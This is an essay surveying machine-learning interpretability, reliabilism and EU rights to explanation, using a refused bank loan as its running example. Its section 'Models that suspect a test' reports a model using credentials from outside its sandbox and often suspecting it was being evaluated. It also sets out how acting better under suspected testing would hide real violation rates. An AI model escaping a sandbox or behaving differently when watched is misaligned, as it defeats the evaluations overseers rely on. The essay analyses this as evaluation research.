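Rudin claims equal accuracy mainly for structured data with meaningful features, meaning tables in which each column already stands for something, such as age, income or number of missed payments. On such data, Rudin finds little difference between neural networks and much simpler methods once analysts have prepared the data well.

Readability can improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

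Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. Many different models usually fit a limited set of records about equally well, and Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Rudin supports this hypothesis about real data by observing that very different algorithms often perform alike.

The hypothesis implies that two equally accurate models can disagree about the applicant. If the bank uses a readable model, she can learn why that model refused her, but not why the bank chose it over an equally accurate one that would have approved her loan.

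Simple models do much worse with images and sound, whose data are raw measurements. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a rule about individual pixels would help no one even if it worked. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages here, and proposes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. One such network identifies a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows it was trained on. It adds up the similarities to reach its answer, so the comparisons are the actual calculation. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from.

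However, the network learns for itself what counts as similar, and its readable last step depends on many earlier steps that people can't read. A birdwatcher can see that it matched two throats, but not whether it matched their colour, texture or lighting.

Even so, Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers interpretability by design the most promising answer to opacity in medical machine learning. Many medical decisions rely on tables of measurements, for which Rudin's claim is most plausible. Her claim is less plausible for writing and translating, because nobody has a short list of rules that does either well.

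### Three ways to be readable

Whether a simple model is readable depends on what a person has to be able to do with it. Lipton distinguishes three notions of transparency:

- **Simulatability:** a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** every input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp.
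- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will arrive at a single solution.

Researchers still sort models this way. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, does so in a benchmark of interpretable methods. The bank's points table is simulatable and decomposable. But Lipton argues that linear models are not always more interpretable than deep networks.

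Suppose the bank replaced its network with a linear model that had 2,000 inputs, one of which was the logarithm of the average balance in months with a late payment, divided by income. The model would not be simulatable, because no loan officer could work through 2,000 multiplications for each applicant. It would not be decomposable either, because a weight of 0.4 on such an input means little to anyone. Lipton grants that the model would keep its algorithmic transparency, because training a linear model provably leads to a unique solution. This guarantee helps the engineer retrain the model but does not help the applicant.

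Analysts often build heavily engineered inputs because they need them for accuracy. Lipton cites work on clinical data in which linear models came close to neural networks only with such inputs. This weakens Rudin's claim, which allows for preparing the data first, because the preparation may produce inputs that nobody can interpret. The complexity has then moved from the model to its inputs. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) similarly argues that when inputs do not correspond to human concepts, even a simple formula gives no guarantee about which concepts a prediction depends on.

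Even a weight on a familiar input can mislead. Lipton notes that vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on what else is in the model. Suppose doctors follow 100 old and 100 young people:

| Group | Vaccinated | Cases among them | Unvaccinated | Cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Young | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 17 (17%) | 100 | 14 (14%) |

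A model that includes only vaccination will give it a positive weight, as if the vaccine caused flu. If the model also includes age, the weight becomes negative, because vaccinated people get flu less often in both age groups. Both models are easy to read, but a reader who takes the first model's weight as the vaccine's effect will be wrong.

Simulatability also declines gradually as models grow. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of models that researchers usually consider interpretable, and to say how they would change if an input changed slightly. People answered less accurately when a model required more operations. So a decision tree or a linear model is not readable just because of its type.

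### Language models built to be read

Since no short list of rules can replace a language model, some researchers have tried to make the networks more readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This left each neuron with few connections, which the researchers hoped would keep different tasks from becoming entangled.

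They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers its kind, and a later part of the network copies that kind to the end of the text.

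Gao and colleagues understood their model's circuit for closing lists well enough to predict a kind of mistake the model would make. The model has to write one closing bracket for a simple list and two for a list inside another list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and writes two if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two. If the list runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model writes only one. When the researchers tested the complete model, it made this kind of mistake. Ordinary models of similar ability did too.

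Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced models. Setting more of the weights to zero in a model of a given size makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Larger sparse models can be both more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

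Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits in detail. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Explaining anything complicated would still require combining thousands of these explanations.

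Another approach costs much less but makes less of the model readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs trained to pass its calculations through 33,732 named concepts just before it chooses each word. Each concept adds a separate amount to a word's score, so an engineer can calculate exactly how much that concept contributed. Another channel carries whatever the named concepts do not cover.

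Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the averages for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In the company's experiments, the loss in performance did not grow as models got larger. But a large network still determines how active each concept is, so an engineer who learns that "financial risk" lowered a score still does not know what the network treats as financial risk. *The Standard Interpretable Model* notes that Steerling's training encourages some of the properties that make its concepts interpretable, but its design does not guarantee them.

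An outside test gives reason for caution. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those who needed urgent help. It caught 47 of 132 dangerous cases written by a physician and missed the other 85. The researchers then adjusted the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of danger. The most successful setting, turning those concepts off, corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made 25 of the 47 correct answers wrong. Turning off random concepts corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, which was not significantly different.

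If the names described what the concepts did, adjusting the relevant ones should have worked better than adjusting random ones. But there are other possible explanations for why it didn't. Basu and colleagues call the concepts medical, but Madsen and colleagues count only 8% of them as medical. The model also chose its words partly at random when the researchers measured its original performance, so some answers might have changed without any adjustment.

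### Do people decide better when they can see the model?

Even a perfectly readable model helps only if people use it well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), with four experiments in which 3,800 people used a linear model to help them estimate apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side.

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its size and how many bedrooms and bathrooms it had. Some people had a model that used only size and number of bathrooms, while others had one that used all eight facts. Some could see the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only the predicted price. The researchers chose the apartments so that, with one exception, both models gave the same rounded prediction. Any difference in people's answers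 therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For comparison, a fifth of them had no model. The others first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and finally estimated the price themselves. The last two were unusual one-bedroom apartments, one with two bathrooms and the other with three. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced both far too high.

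People who could see the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they had learned how it worked. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input model followed theirs, even though it was more accurate than they were. Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting the model's mistake on the three-bathroom apartment, where they stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not see the weights.

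The other experiments tested possible reasons for this:

| Experiment | People | Main change | Effect of visible weights on correcting serious mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the national level | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated each price before seeing the model | No significant effect |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Harmful without the warning; no significant effect with it |

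The second experiment ruled out New York's high prices as the cause. The third measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who first guessed $600,000, saw a prediction of $1 million and settled on $800,000 had moved halfway. People moved about as far with the visible two-input model as with the hidden eight-input one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself, so they didn't notice how odd it was. Alternatively, people who understood the model may have stayed close to its inflated price because they had just written it down as their guess. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the harm remained when the researchers dropped the guessing step in the fourth experiment. It disappeared only when a message told people that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. More detail also made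 things worse in the first two experiments, where people who saw all eight weights made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

Seeing how a model works may also give people too much confidence in it. In the first experiment, people rated the visible two-input model as slightly more likely to be right than the hidden eight-input one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, although their own estimates were no better with the visible model. This difference did not appear in the second experiment. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which charts from the tools LIME and SHAP often gave data scientists a false sense of security.

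These results do not show that models should be hidden from their users. The participants were members of the public making a series of quick estimates, and an experienced loan officer might notice an odd application whatever else is on the screen. The experiments also used only one kind of model and one task.

The researchers' own work is evidence for readable models. They knew that apartments with too many bathrooms would fool the model because they had read its weights, and they say that finding such cases would have been harder with a black box. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. Patients with asthma had died less often in the records because doctors had treated them more aggressively. Using the model to decide who needed urgent care would have put these patients in danger, but a doctor who saw asthma listed as a protective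 factor could have recognised the problem at once.

Readable models therefore seem most useful to people who are looking for faults and have time to find them. An auditor could study the bank's points table for a day and find the applicants it scores wrongly. A loan officer with forty files to finish might do better with a warning that an application is unusual, and with an instruction to judge it before seeing the score.

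### What different people want to know

People also differ in how much they want to understand how a model works. Smith and colleagues surveyed 400 people about generative AI, which produces text or images. The respondents were 250 users, 94 people who build AI systems or products, and 56 people who work on AI policy. All three groups put accurate output and the protection of personal data first. Builders were significantly more likely than users to prioritize understanding how a system works. Users cared more about sources they could check, and policymakers cared more about information on training data, independent audits and effects on society.

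Only 28% of users surveyed said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. One of the features all three groups most lacked was an indication of how certain a system's answer is. The survey measured what people believed was available, so some users may have missed features that exist. The researchers recruited most of the policymakers through personal contacts, which makes that group less representative.

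What people want also depends on what they are doing. When the survey described a low-stakes question, 12% of users chose a statement of what the system should not be used for as one of the three most useful features, compared with 44% when it described a question about health. A person can act on such a statement without following the model's calculations, and a developer can provide one for a neural network as easily as for a list of three rules.

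## Can an opaque system be relied on and learned from?

Perhaps people could use a system's track record to decide whether to trust its outputs, without knowing how it works. Understanding the system might then be useful but unnecessary.

In Beisbart's view, AlphaFold 2's good record justifies us in believing its next prediction. The record is evidence that the prediction is true, but it doesn't explain why the protein folds into that shape or how the network worked it out, which a biologist may also want to know.

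### Trusting a system because of its record

Durán and Formanek developed this idea for simulations under the name computational reliabilism. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A reliable machine that made a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, while a good cup that a bad machine made by luck gives little reason to expect another. A customer can know that a machine is reliable without knowing how it works.

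Goldman's theory does not require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add a requirement of this kind, because scientists have to defend their methods. A simulation may be sound in every other way and still give bad results because its random-number generator is faulty. So the generator needs evidence of its own, and so does the test of the generator. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. They accept four kinds of evidence:

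- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- agreement among models that rest on different assumptions
- a history of which methods have worked and which have failed
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak evidence by itself

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses and argue that, if it is reliable, hospital staff are justified in trusting a dose even though nobody can trace how the system calculated it.

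Durán and Jongsma also argue that a post-hoc explanation would not settle the matter, because the doctor would need a reason to trust the program that produced it, and that program may be just as opaque as the original. This objection does not apply to a model like the six-line points table, which needs no separate explanation. They also call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism does not require it.

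How much a record proves depends on how bad the errors would be. Suppose specialists check 300 of the system's doses and find no dangerous mistake. If the system made such mistakes 1% of the time, it would have only a 5% chance of passing (0.99³⁰⁰), so the true rate is probably lower. But a system that made one dangerous mistake in 1,000 would pass about 74% of the time, and would harm about ten of the next 10,000 patients. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) notes that Humphreys raised this problem under the name "statistically insignificant but serious errors".

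Even a justified belief in an algorithm's prediction does not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can trust the prediction and say they are putting safety first.

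### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque medical AI by comparing it with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still cannot fully explain why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. Doctors rely on these drugs because studies show they work. London adds that plausible explanations in medicine have often turned out to be wrong. A doctor who preferred a less accurate system because it came with an explanation might give up real benefits for a false sense of security.

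The comparison shows that good medicine does not always require a known mechanism, but it also sets a high standard of evidence. In a randomised trial, researchers give a drug to some patients and not to others, then compare the outcomes. A test on stored records measures how often a model's output matches the record, not whether patients do better when doctors use the model.

A tablet also has the same chemistry in every hospital, whereas a model's performance depends on local scanners, patients and record-keeping practices, so each hospital needs its own evidence that the model is reliable. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

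### When a good record misleads

In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 ID photos to distinguish people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police from people with no convictions. It scored 0.954, meaning that, given one random photo from each group, it would rank the two correctly about 95% of the time. To check that it had not just memorised the photos, they assigned the labels at random and retrained it. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance, so the original network had evidently found a real difference between the two sets of photos.

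Durán still considers the network unreliable. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang had no good reason to think that a face reveals it. Durán therefore wants evidence about more than technical performance. A program's concepts should fit what scientists know about the subject, and other researchers should have examined its results.

This is sensible, but it is a problem for a theory that defines reliability by how often outputs are true. If the network kept its accuracy on new people everywhere, it would meet that part of the definition, whatever criminologists thought of it. The better objection is that it probably would not stay that accurate. Testers who know the subject have reason to suspect that the network relies on something peculiar to these photos, and they can use that knowledge to decide what to vary.

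The hospital model that rated asthma as protective had a different fault. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, recounts that the most accurate model in that project was a neural network. The researchers had assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Further tests on hospital records would have supported the network, because the asthma patients in them had survived. The researchers noticed the problem in a readable model trained on the same data, inferred that the network had probably learned the same thing, and did not put the network into use. In this case they needed some transparency to discover that the records were evidence about the risk of dying in hospital, not at home.

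A model can also fail when its data change in ways nobody can identify. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes a study that used about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes. Given a single galaxy, a model could estimate the amount of matter in that galaxy's universe to within about 10%. But a model trained on galaxies from one family of simulations failed on galaxies from another, and vice versa. Because the model was opaque, the researchers could not easily tell what it had relied on.

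The bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the network wrongly refuses everyone from one district, the bank will have no borrowers there whose repayments could reveal the mistake. The bank could lend to a random sample of the people the network rejects, which would be the nearest thing to a drug trial, but it would have to accept the losses.

The applicant has even less evidence. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people with a stake in a system, including the public, cannot responsibly assume that its results are correct. Under reliabilism, she doesn't need to know how the network works, but she would still need the bank's test results.

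### Models that suspect a test

A record is useful only if a system behaves in tests much as it does in use. Recent language models give reason to doubt this. In November 2026 Anthropic tested its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain a model. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

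However, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

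A model that behaves better when it suspects a test could seem much safer than it is. Suppose it never breaks the rules when it suspects a test, and breaks them 5% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests but only 10% of real tasks, testers will see violations in 0.2% of runs, while users will see them in 4.5%. Running more of the same tests would make testers more confident in the 0.2% figure without bringing it closer to the rate users see.

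Neither finding shows that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without believing it is one, and it could suspect a test and act no differently. But the findings mean that a low rate of bad behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it looks. London's comparison fails here because a drug cannot respond to being in a trial.

Testers can look for such suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but the model may not write it down. They could also look for it in the network's internal activity. Either way, they need some insight into the system to judge its record, so reliabilism cannot fully replace transparency for models like these.

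### Are people any less opaque?

Defenders of opaque systems often reply that human reasoning is opaque too. Zerilli and colleagues developed this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). Durán and Jongsma summarise them as rejecting the assumptions that AI should meet a higher standard of transparency than people do and that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. Zerilli and colleagues think practical explanations, like the reasons a judge gives for a sentence, should be enough for AI as well.

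Søgaard goes further and argues that people are harder to inspect than networks. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. She diagnoses the condition in Eric, who has bushy eyebrows and trouble breathing at night. Eric, who noticed her looking at his eyebrows, complains to the health authorities, but they have no good way to find out what influenced her. Mary may not know herself, because people are often wrong about their own motives, and her behaviour reveals little. By contrast, an engineer could print out every step of a network's calculation.

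The printout would be too long to understand, but the engineer can instead run the network again on Eric's file with only the eyebrows changed. This test is impossible with Mary, because nobody can return her to the state she was in before the appointment and show her a different Eric.

Uwe Peters replies in *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons* (2022) that this comparison leaves out what happens after people give reasons. Someone who explains a decision often tries to make later decisions consistent with the explanation. If a loan officer tells one applicant that a missed payment was decisive, she has a motive to treat the next applicant with a missed payment the same way, and her colleagues can criticise her if she does not. Even if her stated reason poorly describes what moved her the first time, it makes her later decisions easier to predict. When an explanation program reports that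 the missed payment was decisive, the report has no such effect on the network's later decisions. Peters warns that such explanations may mislead people, who are used to reasons that commit the person who gives them.

Peters claims only that this happens frequently, and Mary cannot correct for a bias she does not know she has. Networks are also more consistent, since the bank's network gives identical applications identical scores, while a tired loan officer may not. But if fifty branches use one network, they all make the same mistakes. Fifty loan officers will probably have different prejudices, so an applicant whom one refuses may succeed with another.

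Zerilli and colleagues are right that it is unfair to demand a complete causal account from a network but not from a person. Some stricter requirements for the network, such as wider testing, are still reasonable because its explanations do not commit it to anything and its errors repeat.

### Learning about the world from a model nobody understands

Scientists usually want more from a model than correct outputs. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that they can use an opaque model to understand the world, and that the main obstacle is link uncertainty rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it models.

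Sullivan begins with an easy-to-follow model. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling studied segregation with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though a coin stays where it is if just 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The model shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, without racist institutions. Even twenty years later, researchers had only limited evidence on whether it arose that way in any real city, and examining the model more closely would not have helped them find out. The lesson is the same whether someone runs the model with coins or on a computer, and whichever coin moves first.

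Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque.

| Network | Evidence linking it to its subject | What people can learn, according to Sullivan |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photos | Extensive, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer | Why some moles need medical attention |
| Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from medical records | Partial | That such prediction is possible, and which correlations to investigate |
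| Guesses sexual orientation from photos of faces | Very weak | Nothing about the origins of sexual orientation |

Researchers trained the Deep Patient network on the records of about 700,000 people and tested it on 78 medical conditions, including schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The researchers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often someone had the test did little to help the network predict the disease. If so, the network was partly relying on doctors' decisions to order tests, not only on signs of disease.

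The third network used photos from dating websites. Given five photos each of a gay and a straight person, it correctly identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the face. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with such hormones, and Sullivan cites other evidence against the theory.

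Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty makes the difference, since the three networks are equally opaque but we learn very different amounts from them. The comparison shows that outside evidence matters. It cannot show that opacity is irrelevant, because opacity is the same in all three cases. Testing that would require comparing an opaque model with a readable one backed by equally good evidence.

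Tim Räz and Beisbart make a related objection in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022). They argue that whether Sullivan is right depends on what "understanding" means. If it is meant in a weak sense, Sullivan may be right, but the claim is modest. If it means being able to explain a phenomenon, then scientists' poor understanding of neural networks limits what they can understand by using them.

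For example, doctors who use the melanoma network can explain that a mole needs a biopsy because its appearance suggests cancer, but they knew that such appearances matter before they had the network. If the network relies on a visual sign that doctors don't know about, nobody can investigate whether that sign is related to the disease until someone works out what it is. Similarly, the CMS physicists could identify their anomalous jets only after finding out which inputs their classifier relied on. Schelling's model is different, because researchers knew its rule from the start and were ignorant only of details that did not matter.

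Sullivan grants that people learn little from a model if they know only its inputs and outputs, and she relies on saliency maps and similar methods to show roughly what a network uses. In her later chapter, she says that such methods supply the necessary details. Her view therefore depends on how well these methods work, and they have serious faults.

### Images of black holes

Black-hole imaging is a hard test for these ideas, because nobody can visit a black hole to check the result. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world, but they leave large gaps in the data, and many different pictures fit what they record. Software has to fill the gaps with assumptions, for example that the picture is fairly smooth. The astronomers therefore compared several imaging methods. They trust the ring because it appeared consistently, but they treat the positions of the bright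 spots on it as products of the software, since those changed from one method to another.

This analysis is slow. The famous image of 2019 used data from 2017, and results published in 2025 used data from 2021. Machine learning could speed it up, and Doboszewski and Elder ask when astronomers could trust an opaque method. They propose four conditions:

1. The training data cover a wide range of physical possibilities.
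2. Researchers keep track of biases that their choices may introduce.
3. They test the method on something they have already studied by other means.
4. When they use it on something new, its results agree with those of independent methods.

The first three are enough for familiar work, such as monitoring a black hole that astronomers have already imaged at the same resolution. For new work, the results must also agree with independent evidence.

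A search for asteroids in the Hubble Space Telescope's archive shows how researchers can use an opaque classifier. More than 11,000 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in the images. Researchers used these to train the classifier, which then found 2,487 new candidates, and experts confirmed 1,701 of them. Doboszewski and Elder see no need to know how the classifier works. But the experts confirmed only 68% of its candidates, so the results deserve trust because of the whole procedure, not the classifier alone. Checking the candidates also does not reveal which trails the classifier missed.

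PRIMO, another method, is easier to follow but more worrying. It learns patterns from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes, without using a deep neural network, and fills gaps in the data with them. Researchers used it to produce an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that was about twice as sharp as the original. Doboszewski and Elder do not trust the extra detail. It is finer than the telescopes can resolve, so it depends on the simulations, and astronomers have no independent way to check it. PRIMO also assumed a mass for the black hole that came partly from the original analysis of the same data, so agreement between the two images would be weaker evidence than it seems.

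The simulations are opaque in a more troubling way. Astronomers compared them with eleven observed facts about Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, and no simulation matched all eleven. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one test when the astronomers ran it for longer. The astronomers cannot tell whether the physics is incomplete, a measurement is wrong, or the calculations are too coarse. Doboszewski and Elder think that this opacity does need to be resolved.

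Astronomers may be able to trust an image from an opaque program, but they cannot explain Sagittarius A* with simulations whose failures they do not understand. The first point supports reliabilism about outputs, and the second supports Räz and Beisbart's view of explanation.

Doboszewski and Elder infer that if opaque methods can be trusted in such difficult conditions, they can probably be trusted in many easier ones. That may be too hopeful for a bank. Astronomers can produce the same image in several independent ways. If the bank trained five different models on its repayment records, all five would lack information about the people it had refused, and their agreement would not make up for the missing information.

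### Proofs that a computer can check

People can sometimes check a mathematical output completely, however opaque the system that produced it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* reports that about 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check.

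Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, one can write the numbers as 2*j* and 2*k*, rewrite their sum as 2(*j* + *k*), and note that this is twice a whole number. Lean requires each step to be justified by a definition, a rule of logic or an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel then checks every step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. The result is the same whether a professor, a student or a neural network wrote the proof.

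Verifying a model's proof directly avoids the difficulty that Durán and Formanek described, in which a computation has too many steps for anyone to check. The proof is a separate object with its own steps, so people can check it without checking the computation that produced it. The model's track record also becomes irrelevant, because a correct proof is equally good whether the model usually fails or never does.

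People still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means. Suppose someone mistakenly defines "even" as "divisible by 4". The kernel will accept a proof that the sum of two such numbers is also divisible by 4, which is true but isn't the theorem they intended to prove. The papers without proof code need more human attention. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that a sign error led to the withdrawal. Such errors are easy to miss in ordinary mathematical writing.

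A checked proof also may not help anyone understand the mathematics. The proof that two even numbers add up to an even number does help, because a reader can see that both numbers consist of pairs and that combining them leaves nothing over. A proof that works through thousands of cases may establish a theorem beyond doubt but leave mathematicians with little idea why it is true. They may be able to find out by studying the proof, simplifying it and looking for its main idea, but this would teach them about the theorem, not about how the model came up with the proof.

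Few uses of AI allow this kind of check. For example, no one can prove that a particular loan applicant would have failed to repay. The only direct way to find out is to lend her the money and see whether she repays it.

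## Does disclosure make the people behind AI systems answerable?

Some of the opacity that Burrell and Müller describe is only secrecy. For example, a bank might score applicants with a simple points table that it keeps secret. It could end that secrecy by telling a rejected applicant why it refused her.

Disclosure can remove this kind of opacity. The last step of the argument for transparency is that someone who understands a decision can also check and contest it. To do so, the applicant needs someone who has to answer her. European law is a good test of this claim because it gives people in her position a right to an explanation.

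### A refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a case much like the refused loan. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically scored her as not creditworthy. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to a decision based solely on automated processing can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and argued that the rest was a trade secret.

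The Vienna court handling the case also saw clear signs that the information the company gave CK contradicted the facts. It showed that she had very good credit, although her actual profile had led to the refusal. The court appointed an expert, who said CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she scored on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the same rule had produced over a year, so she could check whether the company was telling the truth.

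The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex the calculation, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The judges held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. They added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

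They therefore rejected the idea that having the information means understanding the decision. The explanation they suggested is close to the one Vaassen thinks a loan applicant needs, and the bank could produce it even for a neural network by running altered applications through the network.

However, the bank would choose which changes to report. Suppose the network would have approved the woman if she had not missed a payment, and would also have approved her despite the missed payment if she had lived in the next district. If the bank's letter mentions only the missed payment, she will blame that and never learn that a different address would have been enough for approval. A regulator could object that the letter leaves out part of the procedure the bank applied, but only if the regulator knew that the district mattered.

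The ruling also limits secrecy. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. CK may therefore never see the formula herself, but the regulator or court can compel the company to show it to them. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

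Her case also shows how long it can take to enforce such a right. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. That decision became final, but the Vienna city authorities declined to enforce it, saying the company had done enough, although it had told CK nothing more. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the original decision, but only on what the law means, so the Vienna court still had to decide what the company must do.

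### Which rights apply now

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might try to avoid it by having a loan officer sign the letter. The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Lenders can still dispute how strongly they rely on the score.

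The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit is broader in this respect because it applies whenever a credit check involves automated processing of personal data. Its text, which Lawplayer reproduces, lets consumers ask for human intervention and for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including its logic and risks. As adopted, the directive required member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026.

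The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adds three duties that people often group together as transparency, although they require telling different people different things.

Article 50 mostly requires that people be told when they are dealing with AI. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026), it covers synthetic content, deepfakes, AI-written text on matters of public interest, emotion recognition, sorting people by biometric data, and systems that interact directly with people. If the applicant had discussed her loan with a chatbot, Article 50 would give her a right to know that it was a chatbot, but not why the bank refused her.

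Article 13 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to provide instructions covering matters such as its accuracy and limitations. This would help the loan officer more than the applicant, especially if the bank bought its model from an outside supplier.

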